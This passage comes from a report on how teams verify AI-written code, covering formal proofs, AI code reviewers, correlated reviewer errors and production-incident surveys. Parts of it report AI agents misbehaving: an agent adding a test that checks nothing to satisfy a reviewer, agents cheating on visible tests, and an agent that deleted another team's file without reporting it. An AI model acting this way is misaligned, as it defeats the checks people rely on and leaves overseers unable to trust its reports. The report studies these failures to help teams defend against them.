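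A proof may also cover only a simplified model of the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The first version also covered a model of the checks rather than the code, but the project still exposed bugs that AI reviewers had missed.

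Every proof depends on other things being right, such as the proof checker and the description of the hardware. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with Lean proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs outside the area that the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) suggests that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified.

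Ordinary tests can check some of the assumptions behind a proof. In the Anthropic–Theorem project, Claude also produced an interpreter, a program that runs code, for part of the Python language, along with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To check whether it behaved like real Python, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known special cases, according to OpenNET.

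People still do much of the work of deciding what to prove. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues used 1,595 agent sessions to verify parts of a compression library, but kept control of the models and specifications themselves (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, for which agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof, roughly 240 per line of code. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

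These proofs also need maintenance, because a change to the code can break them. Projects can check them automatically, as they do with tests. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* says that four verification tools now run in the regular automated checks on the standard library of the Rust programming language.

The web shop has no clear rule for what makes its home page correct, so it would gain little from trying to prove that. The price calculation is a better candidate because it is short, its rule is exact and mistakes cost money. It would be useful to prove that the amount charged always equals the discount rule applied to the shop's own prices, whatever a customer's browser sends. The insecure version would fail that proof, but only if whoever wrote the property had included browsers that send false data.

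## Using AI to review AI-written code

Tests and proofs compare code with a rule someone has already stated exactly. An AI reviewer can work from an ordinary ticket, so it may notice that the web shop's discount starts just above €100 instead of at €100, even if nobody wrote a test for an order of exactly €100. It may also miss the mistake or flag correct code.

### From a change to a verdict

The review usually starts when someone opens a pull request. The tool sends an AI model the diff and whatever else the team has chosen to include, such as nearby files, coding conventions, the ticket and the test results. Simple tools call the model once, while more elaborate ones let it search the repository and write and run its own tests.

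The model returns a list of findings. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compares models at this task, each finding has a file, a range of lines, a type (such as bug or security), a severity, a description and sometimes a suggested fix. In the shop, the reviewer might mark the line `if total > 100` as a high-severity bug, cite "€100 or more" in the ticket and propose `>=`.

Some AI reviewers also give a pass-or-fail verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave models the original request and the full repository, but withheld the messages of the agent that wrote the change. The models could fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, and remarks about style went into the feedback. The verdict was unreadable in 15 of 810 reviews, so a team that uses these verdicts to block merges should treat an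 unreadable verdict as no approval.

The team decides what happens when the AI reviewer finds a problem. It may let developers ignore the comments, or block the merge until the reviewer passes the change or a person overrides it. It can also send the comments back to the coding agent, which revises the code and requests another review. This loop is fast, but it pushes the agent to satisfy the reviewer, which it can sometimes do without fixing the fault. For example, if the reviewer flags a calculation that has no test, the agent can add a test that checks nothing.

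Developers leave many AI review comments unused. Kodus, a company that sells AI review, reports in *State of AI Code Review 2026* that developers implemented 33% of 180,739 suggestions, although the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% in eight months. An unused suggestion may have been wrong, trivial, or correct but overlooked, so these rates don't measure accuracy. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) examined 7,416 comments by AI reviewers and other bots on pull requests opened by agents. It found that the comments were generally clear and concise but only moderately relevant to the code change, and it recommends fewer, better-targeted comments.

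### How common AI review is

According to Kerner, 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. In the same survey, which a seller of AI review sponsored, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organizations that use both AI and human review. "Rely on" could mean anything from an optional first reading to the only check before the merge.

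The survey also found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This protects a team from false alarms but not from faults the AI misses. Suppose a change has ten faults, and the AI reviewer makes eight comments, five of them correct. A colleague who checks all eight will discard the three false alarms, but the five faults the AI missed will remain. She may even trust the change more because she has seen five faults fixed.

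Few organizations have decided how much an AI approval should count. Only 14% of respondents reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 42% said their organizations apply guidelines inconsistently and another 42% said their organizations leave the decision to each team.

### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models on 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. Based on stricter tests and their own recheck, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

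| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Average cost, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. These were difficult cases, because tests had already removed the obvious failures, but they are also the cases that most need a reviewer. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes with no recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Teams that buy AI review should therefore find out which setting it uses.

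By the researchers' count, about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. Out of 100 such changes, Opus at medium effort would stop about nine of the 17 wrong ones and reject about five of the 83 correct ones. This would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. The gain is worth nine cents a review, but it is too small to justify merging changes based on the AI review alone.

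The true miss rate may be lower. Another Claude model compared the failing tests with the original requests and judged that the request clearly required the tested behavior for only six of the 55 wrong changes. It judged that the request did not require the behavior for 32, so a reviewer that accepted those changes may have been right. Without those 32 changes, the sample is too small to show that higher effort helps. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer to block changes, so the unflattering result runs against their interest.

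*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 historical pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. The best systems found about a third of these defects. When the two strongest models also criticized and revised their own reviews, they found nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. The models tested are several generations old, and current ones may do better.

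In their evaluation, AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A developer who used it every day would see mostly sensible advice and have no way of noticing the defects it missed. The tool probably caught more than the 8.1% suggests, because a pull request may contain real faults besides the known ones, and comments about those counted as useful. Still, Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what to merge.

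*From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark that tested models over several rounds of comments and revisions, also found that they consistently missed many defects. False alarms were the larger problem in *SWR-Bench* (2025). Fewer than 10% of the comments from several review tools matched a real issue, and some combinations of tool and model produced more than seven false alarms per pull request. If each comment takes two minutes to check, a developer using a tool that is right 10% of the time spends 20 minutes to find each real problem. Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected far fewer correct changes, probably because they had newer models, could run the code and had instructions to ignore minor points.

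### Two reviewers and their shared blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a team might add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 defects. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, and 4 defects get through. If they both miss the same defects, all 20 still get through.

The number that gets through is

100 × m × c

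where m is the share of defects that the first reviewer misses and c is the share of those that the second reviewer misses too. With m at 20%, a c of 60% would let 12 defects through, three times as many as independence would.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides figures for c. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Different models reviewed the results, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of Claude missed 94 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 ÷ 150). They both missed 65, because GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all errors.

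The mixed pair still did better than two Claude reviews, finding 56.7% of the errors against 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well, and the remaining difference could be chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer, whether or not it missed different errors. This pair was also among the best combinations Song compared, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%.

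Engineers have known for decades that separately written programs tend to fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

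The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague ticket can lead two reviewers to make the same mistake, just as it can lead an agent to make the same mistake in its code and its tests.

Even partial independence is useful. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131.

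The benefit may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were both highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither study measured code review, but if the trend holds there, better reviewers could together miss more defects. Under the formula, if each reviewer improves from 20 misses to 10 while c rises from 20% to 60%, the number of defects both miss rises from 4 to 6.

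### Choosing a different model

Developers often have one company's agent write the code and another's review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the possible pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

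| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five that had worked, while GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar tendency to overcorrect when models judge whether code meets its requirements. These results are a good reason to have AI reviewers comment on code instead of rewriting it, and to rerun the tests after every fix.

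Having a different model review the code helped only when the reviewer was the stronger programmer. Claude alone also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, at about half the cost per task. A team with access to both would have done best on these contest problems by having Claude write the code. But such problems are short and precisely specified, and a reviewer may help more in a large system, where the writer can overlook existing code.

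### Whether models favor their own code

GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points from reviewing its own work, so self-review can help. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review their own code after a mathematical tool had proved it vulnerable. The models recognized the problem in 70 of 89 cases, so they evidently knew about these flaws but hadn't applied that knowledge while writing. However, the prompt was specifically about security, and all the code was vulnerable, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

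Earlier research found that AI judges can prefer text that resembles their own, and the same could happen with code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures this with a bias coefficient. The judge's answer and the test result each count as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and the coefficient is the average of the judge's answer minus the test result. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the judge is too generous.

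Of Shen and colleagues' 90 changes, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong ones and rejected two correct ones, which gives a coefficient of (26 − 2) ÷ 90, or about 0.27. The model was lenient, but the changes came from many different agents, so this isn't evidence that it favors its own code. Showing favoritism would require a higher coefficient for the model's own code than for equally good code by others. For a team, the distinction matters less than it seems, because a model that repeats its own misunderstanding during review will approve the code even if it has no preference for its own work.

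### What to show the reviewer

Reviewing work in a new session has shown only a small benefit, though it seems likely to make the reviewer more independent because the model no longer has the conversation in which it justified its choices. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be chance. It did clearly worse, at 21.7%, when asked for another review in the same session.

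A new session costs almost nothing, so a team has little reason not to use one, but it shouldn't count repeated runs as separate opinions. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 changes again at high effort, every verdict stayed the same.

Giving an AI reviewer the author's explanation of the code is riskier than giving it the ticket. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' security verdicts on identical code changed with the named author, the wording of the task and an earlier verdict. A coding agent's confident summary could have a similar effect. It is safer to let the reviewer reach a verdict from the ticket and the code before it sees the summary and compares the two.

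Song also tried withholding the original request. The strongest reviewer's score barely changed, and the weaker ones scored slightly higher. But many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions, which a reviewer can find without seeing the request. In the shop example, though, a reviewer can learn only from the ticket that an order of exactly €100 gets the discount.

The reviewer also needs test results from the team's own system, not just the agent's claim that everything passed. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a file another team was using and finished without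 reporting it.

Instructions can make cheating more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated, so rejection did not reliably stop others from copying it. A team that runs several agents on one project should therefore remove rejected shortcuts from the agents' shared records and keep some tests where the agents can neither read nor edit them.

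### Whether only AI review can keep up

The best argument for AI review is that it can handle more code than people can. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that review used to work because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. Agents now write code faster than the engineer can read it. Sonar now puts AI's share of committed code at 65%, up from 42% in its previous survey. Osmani uses coding agents to sort incoming pull requests on his own projects, and considers the tools that produce the extra code his best means of keeping up with it.

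In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at high effort reviewed a change in a median of 49 seconds, at an average cost of 12 cents. At that price, reviewing all 3,478 pull requests that A Place for Mom's team opened in ten months would have cost about $420, although larger changes would cost more. The reviews can also run at the same time, which largely avoids the queues that form for human reviewers.

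However, the number of missed faults also grows with volume. If an AI reviewer accepts 47% of wrong changes, a team that produces 100 wrong changes a month will merge 47 of them, and one that produces 300 will merge about 140. Even though the reviewer checks every change, users encounter three times as many faults. To keep that number steady while volume triples, the team would have to cut the miss rate to about 16% or have its agents make fewer mistakes.

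AI review also doesn't free people from the work if they verify every comment, as most respondents to the LeadDev survey do. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms can even lengthen the queue for human review. Tests, scanners and proof checkers also run on every change, so they too can grow with the amount of code. They are narrower than an AI reviewer, but their mistakes have different causes, so they are more likely than another copy of the same model to catch what it misses.

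The better case for AI review is that it can remove many faults before a colleague opens the change, leaving her more time for questions that depend on knowing what the company wants. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) similarly predicts that developers will move from reading every line to checking intent. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst at the research firm Efficiently Connected, told Kerner that AI can help with review but that he wouldn't want the agent that wrote the code "to be the final validator".

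How much a colleague can safely leave to the AI reviewer depends on the team's code, and the team can measure it. The team could collect 20 past changes that caused faults and 20 that caused none, remove any mention of what happened later, and run the AI reviewer on all 40. If the reviewer finds the fault in ten of the bad changes, its true detection rate is probably between 30% and 70%. That range is wide but more informative than a count of helpful comments. The team can also use the good changes to estimate how often the reviewer would have blocked working code.

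## What happens after release

In TestMu AI's survey, 44% of teams said more faults were reaching users, as we would expect if checking has fallen behind. Other 2026 surveys covered incidents, which are faults serious enough to disrupt a live system.

### Surveys of production incidents

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by LeadDev in October, reported that four in five organizations had experienced outages because of AI code. The figure comes from Undo, a seller of debugging tools, which hired the research firm Coleman Parkes to run the survey, according to InfoQ. It isn't from LeadDev's own survey on code review, so the LeadDev claim and the Undo survey are one piece of evidence. The very similar figure from Sauce Labs comes from a separate survey.

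Two more vendors asked related questions. Qodo, which sells AI code review, published *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), and New Relic, which sells monitoring software, published *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026).

| Sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauce Labs | 400 US executives and engineering leaders | They had traced a production incident directly to AI-generated code | 80% |
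| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | In the past six months they had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools | 81% |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at US enterprises | They had at least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Qodo | The same 500 | AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage | 25% |
| New Relic | Technology leaders | They see more incidents when AI-generated code ships | 78% |

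Qodo's two results show how much the figures depend on wording. An incident can be as minor as a checkout page that loads slowly for ten minutes. Far fewer companies have had a complete outage. Undo asked about incidents and outages together, so LeadDev's "four in five" is too high for outages alone. Undo also chose companies that develop mission-critical software in complex codebases, where faults are expensive and AI tools are more likely to miss something, so its result may not apply to a typical web shop.

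In most of these surveys, as in TestMu AI's question about merging, one case is enough for a yes. If only one in 600 AI-assisted changes causes an incident, a company that ships 1,000 of them in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident. None of the published results gives the equivalent figure for human-written code, which would probably also be high.

New Relic's question is more useful because it is about a change in the number of incidents. Its summary is headed "78% more incidents", but 78% is the share of respondents who see more incidents, and the increase could be any size. Most respondents also rated AI-generated code above human-written code at review. Both results could occur because AI's mistakes are hard to see in a diff, or because the code is better but there is much more of it. According to IT Brief UK, nearly 62% said their teams often trust AI-generated code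 enough to ship it without line-by-line checking.

Some of the other figures are probably more precise than the respondents' knowledge. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), based on the experience of 200 leaders in reliability and operations, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production after passing its tests. Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code ships before engineers fully understand it. To measure either share, a company would have to record which code AI wrote and track it after release, which few companies do.

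### What testers report

DeviQA (2026), which provides software testers to clients, surveyed professional testers. Of these, 52% said they had seen more bugs since developers began using AI, 45% had seen no change and 2% had seen fewer. The most common faults were logic errors and unhandled edge cases. Only 10% named security flaws, but functional testers don't usually look for those.

DeviQA says 300 people answered its survey, but its percentages don't fit that number. With 300 answers, a percentage rounded to one decimal place must end in .0, .3 or .7. But DeviQA reports 64.5% for active AI use, 51.6% for more bugs and 58.1% for more testing work, which match 20, 16 and 18 people out of 31. Its breakdown by experience also fits groups of five, ten, eight and eight, a total of 31. The report mentions "the single SDET", a developer who specializes in automated testing, although SDETs supposedly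 made up a fifth of the sample. If only 31 people answered, the margin of error on the 51.6% who see more bugs is about 18 percentage points, so the survey can't establish whether most testers do.

These answers are also impressions, as DeviQA acknowledges. It cites a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Testers could misjudge the number of bugs just as badly. DeviQA also says no respondent reported extra testing staff, but this is weak evidence because it never asked about staffing. Sauce Labs found that 64% of organizations had added dedicated testing staff this year.

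The results of mabl's survey are less alarming. For the second year in a row, 35% of its respondents said that customers find most of their production bugs. Among teams using AI, 41% said it had improved code quality and reduced the need for testing, while 37% said it produced code faster but at lower quality.

The unchanged 35% is limited evidence against a sharp decline in testing. It measures who finds the bugs, so it would stay the same if customers and testers both found twice as many. mabl later describes the result as "35% of bugs" reaching production, but its survey doesn't support that, because a company counts towards the 35% whether customers find six of its ten production bugs or all ten.

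### More faults or worse code

As in the earlier web shop example, the number of failures can rise even as each release becomes safer. A team that goes from 100 releases a month with a 5% change failure rate to 200 with a 4% rate will have eight failures a month instead of five. To stay at five, it would have to cut its rate to 2.5%.

The two numbers are useful for different decisions. The eight failures determine how many customers complain and how often engineers have to get up at night. The 4% is a better guide to whether the checks before release are working.

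Company records are similarly ambiguous. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that bugs per developer rose by 54% in its 2026 data, compared with 9% in the previous year's. Developers in the 2026 data also merged 16% more pull requests, so bugs per pull request rose by roughly a third (1.54 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 1.33). But the average pull request was 51% larger, so bugs per unit of changed code would have fallen by about 12% (1.54 ÷ (1.16 × 1.51) ≈ 0.88).

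This calculation is rough because Faros may have averaged its figures over different groups of teams. It also makes AI look better than it should if agents write more lines than a person would for the same feature. Bugs per completed feature would be a fairer measure, but features are hard to count.

The change failure rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on how much a team puts into each release. Suppose every change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases each change separately has a 1% failure rate. If it bundles 20 changes into each release, about 18% of its releases will fail (1 − 0.99^20), even though the code is the same. A team that moves to smaller releases when it adopts AI could therefore see its failure rate fall while its code gets worse. Reports of the rate should also give the number of changes per release.

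### Defects in the code itself

Studies of code don't rely on people's impressions, but most examine the code before release. In December 2025, CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests, 320 written with AI and 150 by people alone. The AI-assisted requests averaged about 10.8 issues each, 1.7 times the average of 6.5 in the human ones.

CodeRabbit's own tool found the issues, so the result depends on what that tool counts as a problem. The count also includes readability issues that no customer would notice. The AI-assisted and human changes may have differed in size and difficulty, and some of the code counted as human may have included unlabeled AI code. The study is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted changes give reviewers more to correct, but it doesn't measure how many of those problems remain after review.

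Reviewers seem to stop many AI-written changes. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analyzed 8.1 million pull requests and found that teams accepted 32.7% of the AI-written ones and 84.4% of the human-written ones, according to DeviQA. Some of the rejected pull requests were probably duplicates or abandoned experiments, but the gap is wide enough that shipped AI code should be considerably better than AI code as first submitted.

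The best-known independent study is old and, like Veracode's recent tests, leaves out the checks that a team would normally run. In 2021, researchers at New York University had GitHub's Copilot write 1,689 programs for 89 situations in which a security mistake was possible. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable, which is close to the 44% failure rate in Veracode's tests.

According to DeviQA, GitHub's scanners flagged broken access control, where a program fails to check who is allowed to do something, in more than 151,000 repositories in 2025. That was 172% more than a year earlier, and GitHub blames AI-generated code that works but leaves out permission checks. Some of the rise could come from growth in the number of repositories, and a scanner's alert indicates a possible weakness, not an attack.

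Other faults may take years to appear. GitClear, which sells code analysis, examined 623 million changed lines and found 81% more duplicated blocks in 2026 than in 2023. Over a similar period, the share of changed lines that developers had moved while reorganizing code fell from 21% to 3.8%. Duplicated code can work at release but fail after a later change. If the web shop calculates its discount in three places and raises the threshold to €120, a developer may update only two of them.

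### Speed and stability

The longest-running evidence on releases comes from DORA, Google's research program. In its 2024 survey, AI adoption was associated with slower and less stable software delivery. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents, adoption was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability (Google Cloud, 2025).

Google Cloud's explanation is that more changes expose weaknesses in later stages of the process. Teams with strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback can absorb the extra changes, while the rest become less stable. The structure of the software matters too. If the shop's discounts, invoices and refunds all depend on one tangled pricing program, any change to it can break all three. Harvey (2025) similarly says in *DORA 2025* that AI's harm to stability often appears when a team's "foundation isn't solid".

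This fits the other evidence, but it is a correlation between survey answers, and pressure to deliver could explain part of it, as with Faros' results. The survey is also getting old, and *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that Google is not running it in 2026. In the 2025 data, 61% of developers had never interacted with an AI agent, according to an interview in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). The results therefore mostly describe code completion and chat assistants.

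*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, cites DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI for a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after adoption. That rise is part of the report's model, and DORA describes the report as a framework with calculations that companies can use for their own budgets, so the 6% shouldn't be treated as a new measurement. The post also attributes to the report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, which matches Faros' figure and has the same problems.

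More recent data from the build-automation company CircleCI points to some improvement. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), based on 28 million automated runs, described most teams as struggling to test, combine and repair their changes. Confident Commit reported from 22 million runs that, by August, the success rate on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low and developers were fixing broken main code sooner. These runs usually happen before users receive the code, so their results could improve while production gets worse. Still, the improvement suggests that some of the trouble early in the year came from teams adjusting to the tools.

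An average can also hide that some teams are improving while others are getting worse. In discussing its second-quarter benchmarks, DX (2026) pointed to growing volatility in change failure rates, which would be consistent with AI helping teams that check code well and hurting those that don't.

### Why it is hard to blame an outage on AI

Most software faults have several causes. When the shop's phone app sold €100 gift cards for €90, an agent had written the code for the discount, but the ticket didn't mention the app, nobody tested it there, and a reviewer approved the change. One manager could correctly record this as an AI incident and another as a testing failure, but a survey with questions only about AI will record it as an AI incident.

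Often nobody knows who or what wrote a faulty line of code. In DeviQA's survey, 19% of testers couldn't say whether their developers used AI, and one experienced test developer with access to the code couldn't tell AI-generated code from human-written code. An engineer can look up the last change to the line, but the repository normally shows who submitted it, not whether AI wrote it. If the fault is a missing check, there may be no line to look up.

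The investigation may also go wrong. In a survey by Undo, which had a commercial interest in the question, 93% of leaders said that an AI tool's hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem.

Even a team that correctly traces its incidents to AI-written changes needs to compare AI's share of incidents with its share of all changes. Suppose AI writes 65% of a team's changes and causes 13 of its last 20 incidents, which is also 65%. "AI causes most of our incidents" would be true, but an AI-written change would be no more likely than a human-written one to cause an incident. If AI caused 17 of the 20, an AI-written change would be about three times as likely to cause one ((17 ÷ 65) ÷ (3 ÷ 35)). If AI-written changes were actually no riskier, 17 or more of the 20 would still be traced to them about 4% of the time. The team would also need to ask whether it gives its agents easier or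 harder tasks than it gives people.

As of mid-2026, DeviQA had found no widely cited account of a security breach at a large company that explicitly traced the cause to AI-written code. Companies seldom publish such details, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often such breaches happen.

### What a team should measure

A team can use its release records, but not national surveys, to find out whether its own checks work. In LeadDev's survey on code review, only 22% of respondents said they track escaped defects, the most direct measure of what the checks have missed.

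| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects | Faults found in production, sorted by severity and by who found them | Nobody counts a fault that nobody notices |
| Change failure rate | Failed releases ÷ all releases | Bundling changes raises it |
| Rework rate | Unplanned releases to fix production faults ÷ all releases | Several repairs for one fault raise it |
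| Rollbacks | Releases withdrawn in favor of an earlier version | Some teams repair the new version instead |
| Time to repair | Time from the start of a fault until users have a working system | One very long outage distorts the average |

DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change failure rate didn't fit well with its other measures, according to RedMonk (2025). Unplanned repairs are usually more common than outright failures, so the rework rate can reveal problems that the failure rate misses.

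When measuring time to repair, it helps to record separately when the fault began, when someone noticed it and when it ended. A crashing checkout gets attention within minutes, but a shop might charge the wrong price for weeks before anybody complains, and then fix it in five minutes. Unfamiliar code can make the repair itself take longer. Respondents to Undo's survey estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. In its report, Undo recommends judging AI tools by defect rates and time to resolution, which Stokel-Walker contrasts with counting lines of code.

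Circei, whose company sells engineering analytics, advises teams to build their own record now because they lose comparison data with every month of unmeasured AI use. But most teams already have release logs, rollback records and incident tickets from before they adopted AI, and they could use these to reconstruct a rough baseline in a few days.

A small team will need months or years of data to tell whether its failure rate has changed. Even if the true rate stays at 5%, about one in eight months with 100 releases will have eight or more failures. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% reliably (with an 80% chance of noticing it and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm), the team would need about 8,100 releases before the change and as many after it. At 100 releases a month, that is nearly seven years on each side. Detecting a doubling to 10% would take about 430 releases on each side, or a little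 over four months.

Teams usually learn more from reading about individual incidents than from watching the monthly rate of escaped defects. For each escaped defect, the team can ask which check should have caught it and whether that check ran. If an integration test would have caught five defects in a row, the team has a good reason to write integration tests, regardless of how the rate changes.

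### Gradual release and quick rollback

A team can also reduce the harm from the faults it misses. The harm from a fault depends on how many people it reaches and for how long, so a simple estimate is

failures × share of customers affected × hours until repair.

When the team had five failures a month, each affecting everyone for two hours, it caused ten hours of full disruption. With 200 releases and eight such failures a month, it causes 16 hours. If it can notice each fault and restore the old version within 15 minutes, the eight failures cause at most two hours.

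Gradual release reduces the share of customers affected. Suppose the team gives each new version to 10% of customers first and catches half of the failures at that stage, again within 15 minutes. The four failures caught early add only a tenth of an hour. The other four reach everyone and add an hour, for a total of about 1.1 hours. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults the first stage misses, so the team would gain more from better monitoring than from reducing the first group to 1%.

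A 1% release may be useless for a small company. If the web shop takes 1,000 orders a day and a fault affects one order in 200, a 1% release covers ten orders a day and has about a 5% chance of including at least one bad order that day. A 20% release has about a 63% chance. The shop should use a larger group or wait longer, and it should choose the customers at random so that it can compare them with everyone else at the same time of day.

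It also has to monitor business figures, because error messages and loading times would look normal while the shop sold gift cards at a discount. The problem would show in the average discount, the number of gift cards sold and the share of orders with a reduced price. Someone who knows the business should choose a few such figures before the release and decide how large a difference will stop the release.

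*AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarizes DORA's advice as small batches, frequent commits and reliable rollbacks. Small batches make rollbacks less disruptive. If a release contains 20 changes and one is faulty, rolling back the release also removes the 19 good ones, and engineers have to work out which change was responsible. A flag for each new feature lets the team act more precisely still, by turning off a single feature, such as a discount, and leaving everything else in place.

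Rollback works badly when a release has changed data. Restoring the old code won't recover the money lost on gift cards that customers have already bought for €90, and the old version may be unable to read a database that the new one has reorganized. Teams usually avoid the second problem by changing the database in steps, so that both versions can use it for a while. An agent might not do this unless told to, so a reviewer should check for it. The team should also practice a rollback on an ordinary working day, since an untested one may fail during an outage.

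Some faults are too serious to expose even a few customers to. If a change exposes the accounts of 1% of the shop's users, turning it off after 15 minutes doesn't make their data private again. Changes to permissions, payments and stored personal data therefore need full checking before release, even if the team can reverse them quickly.
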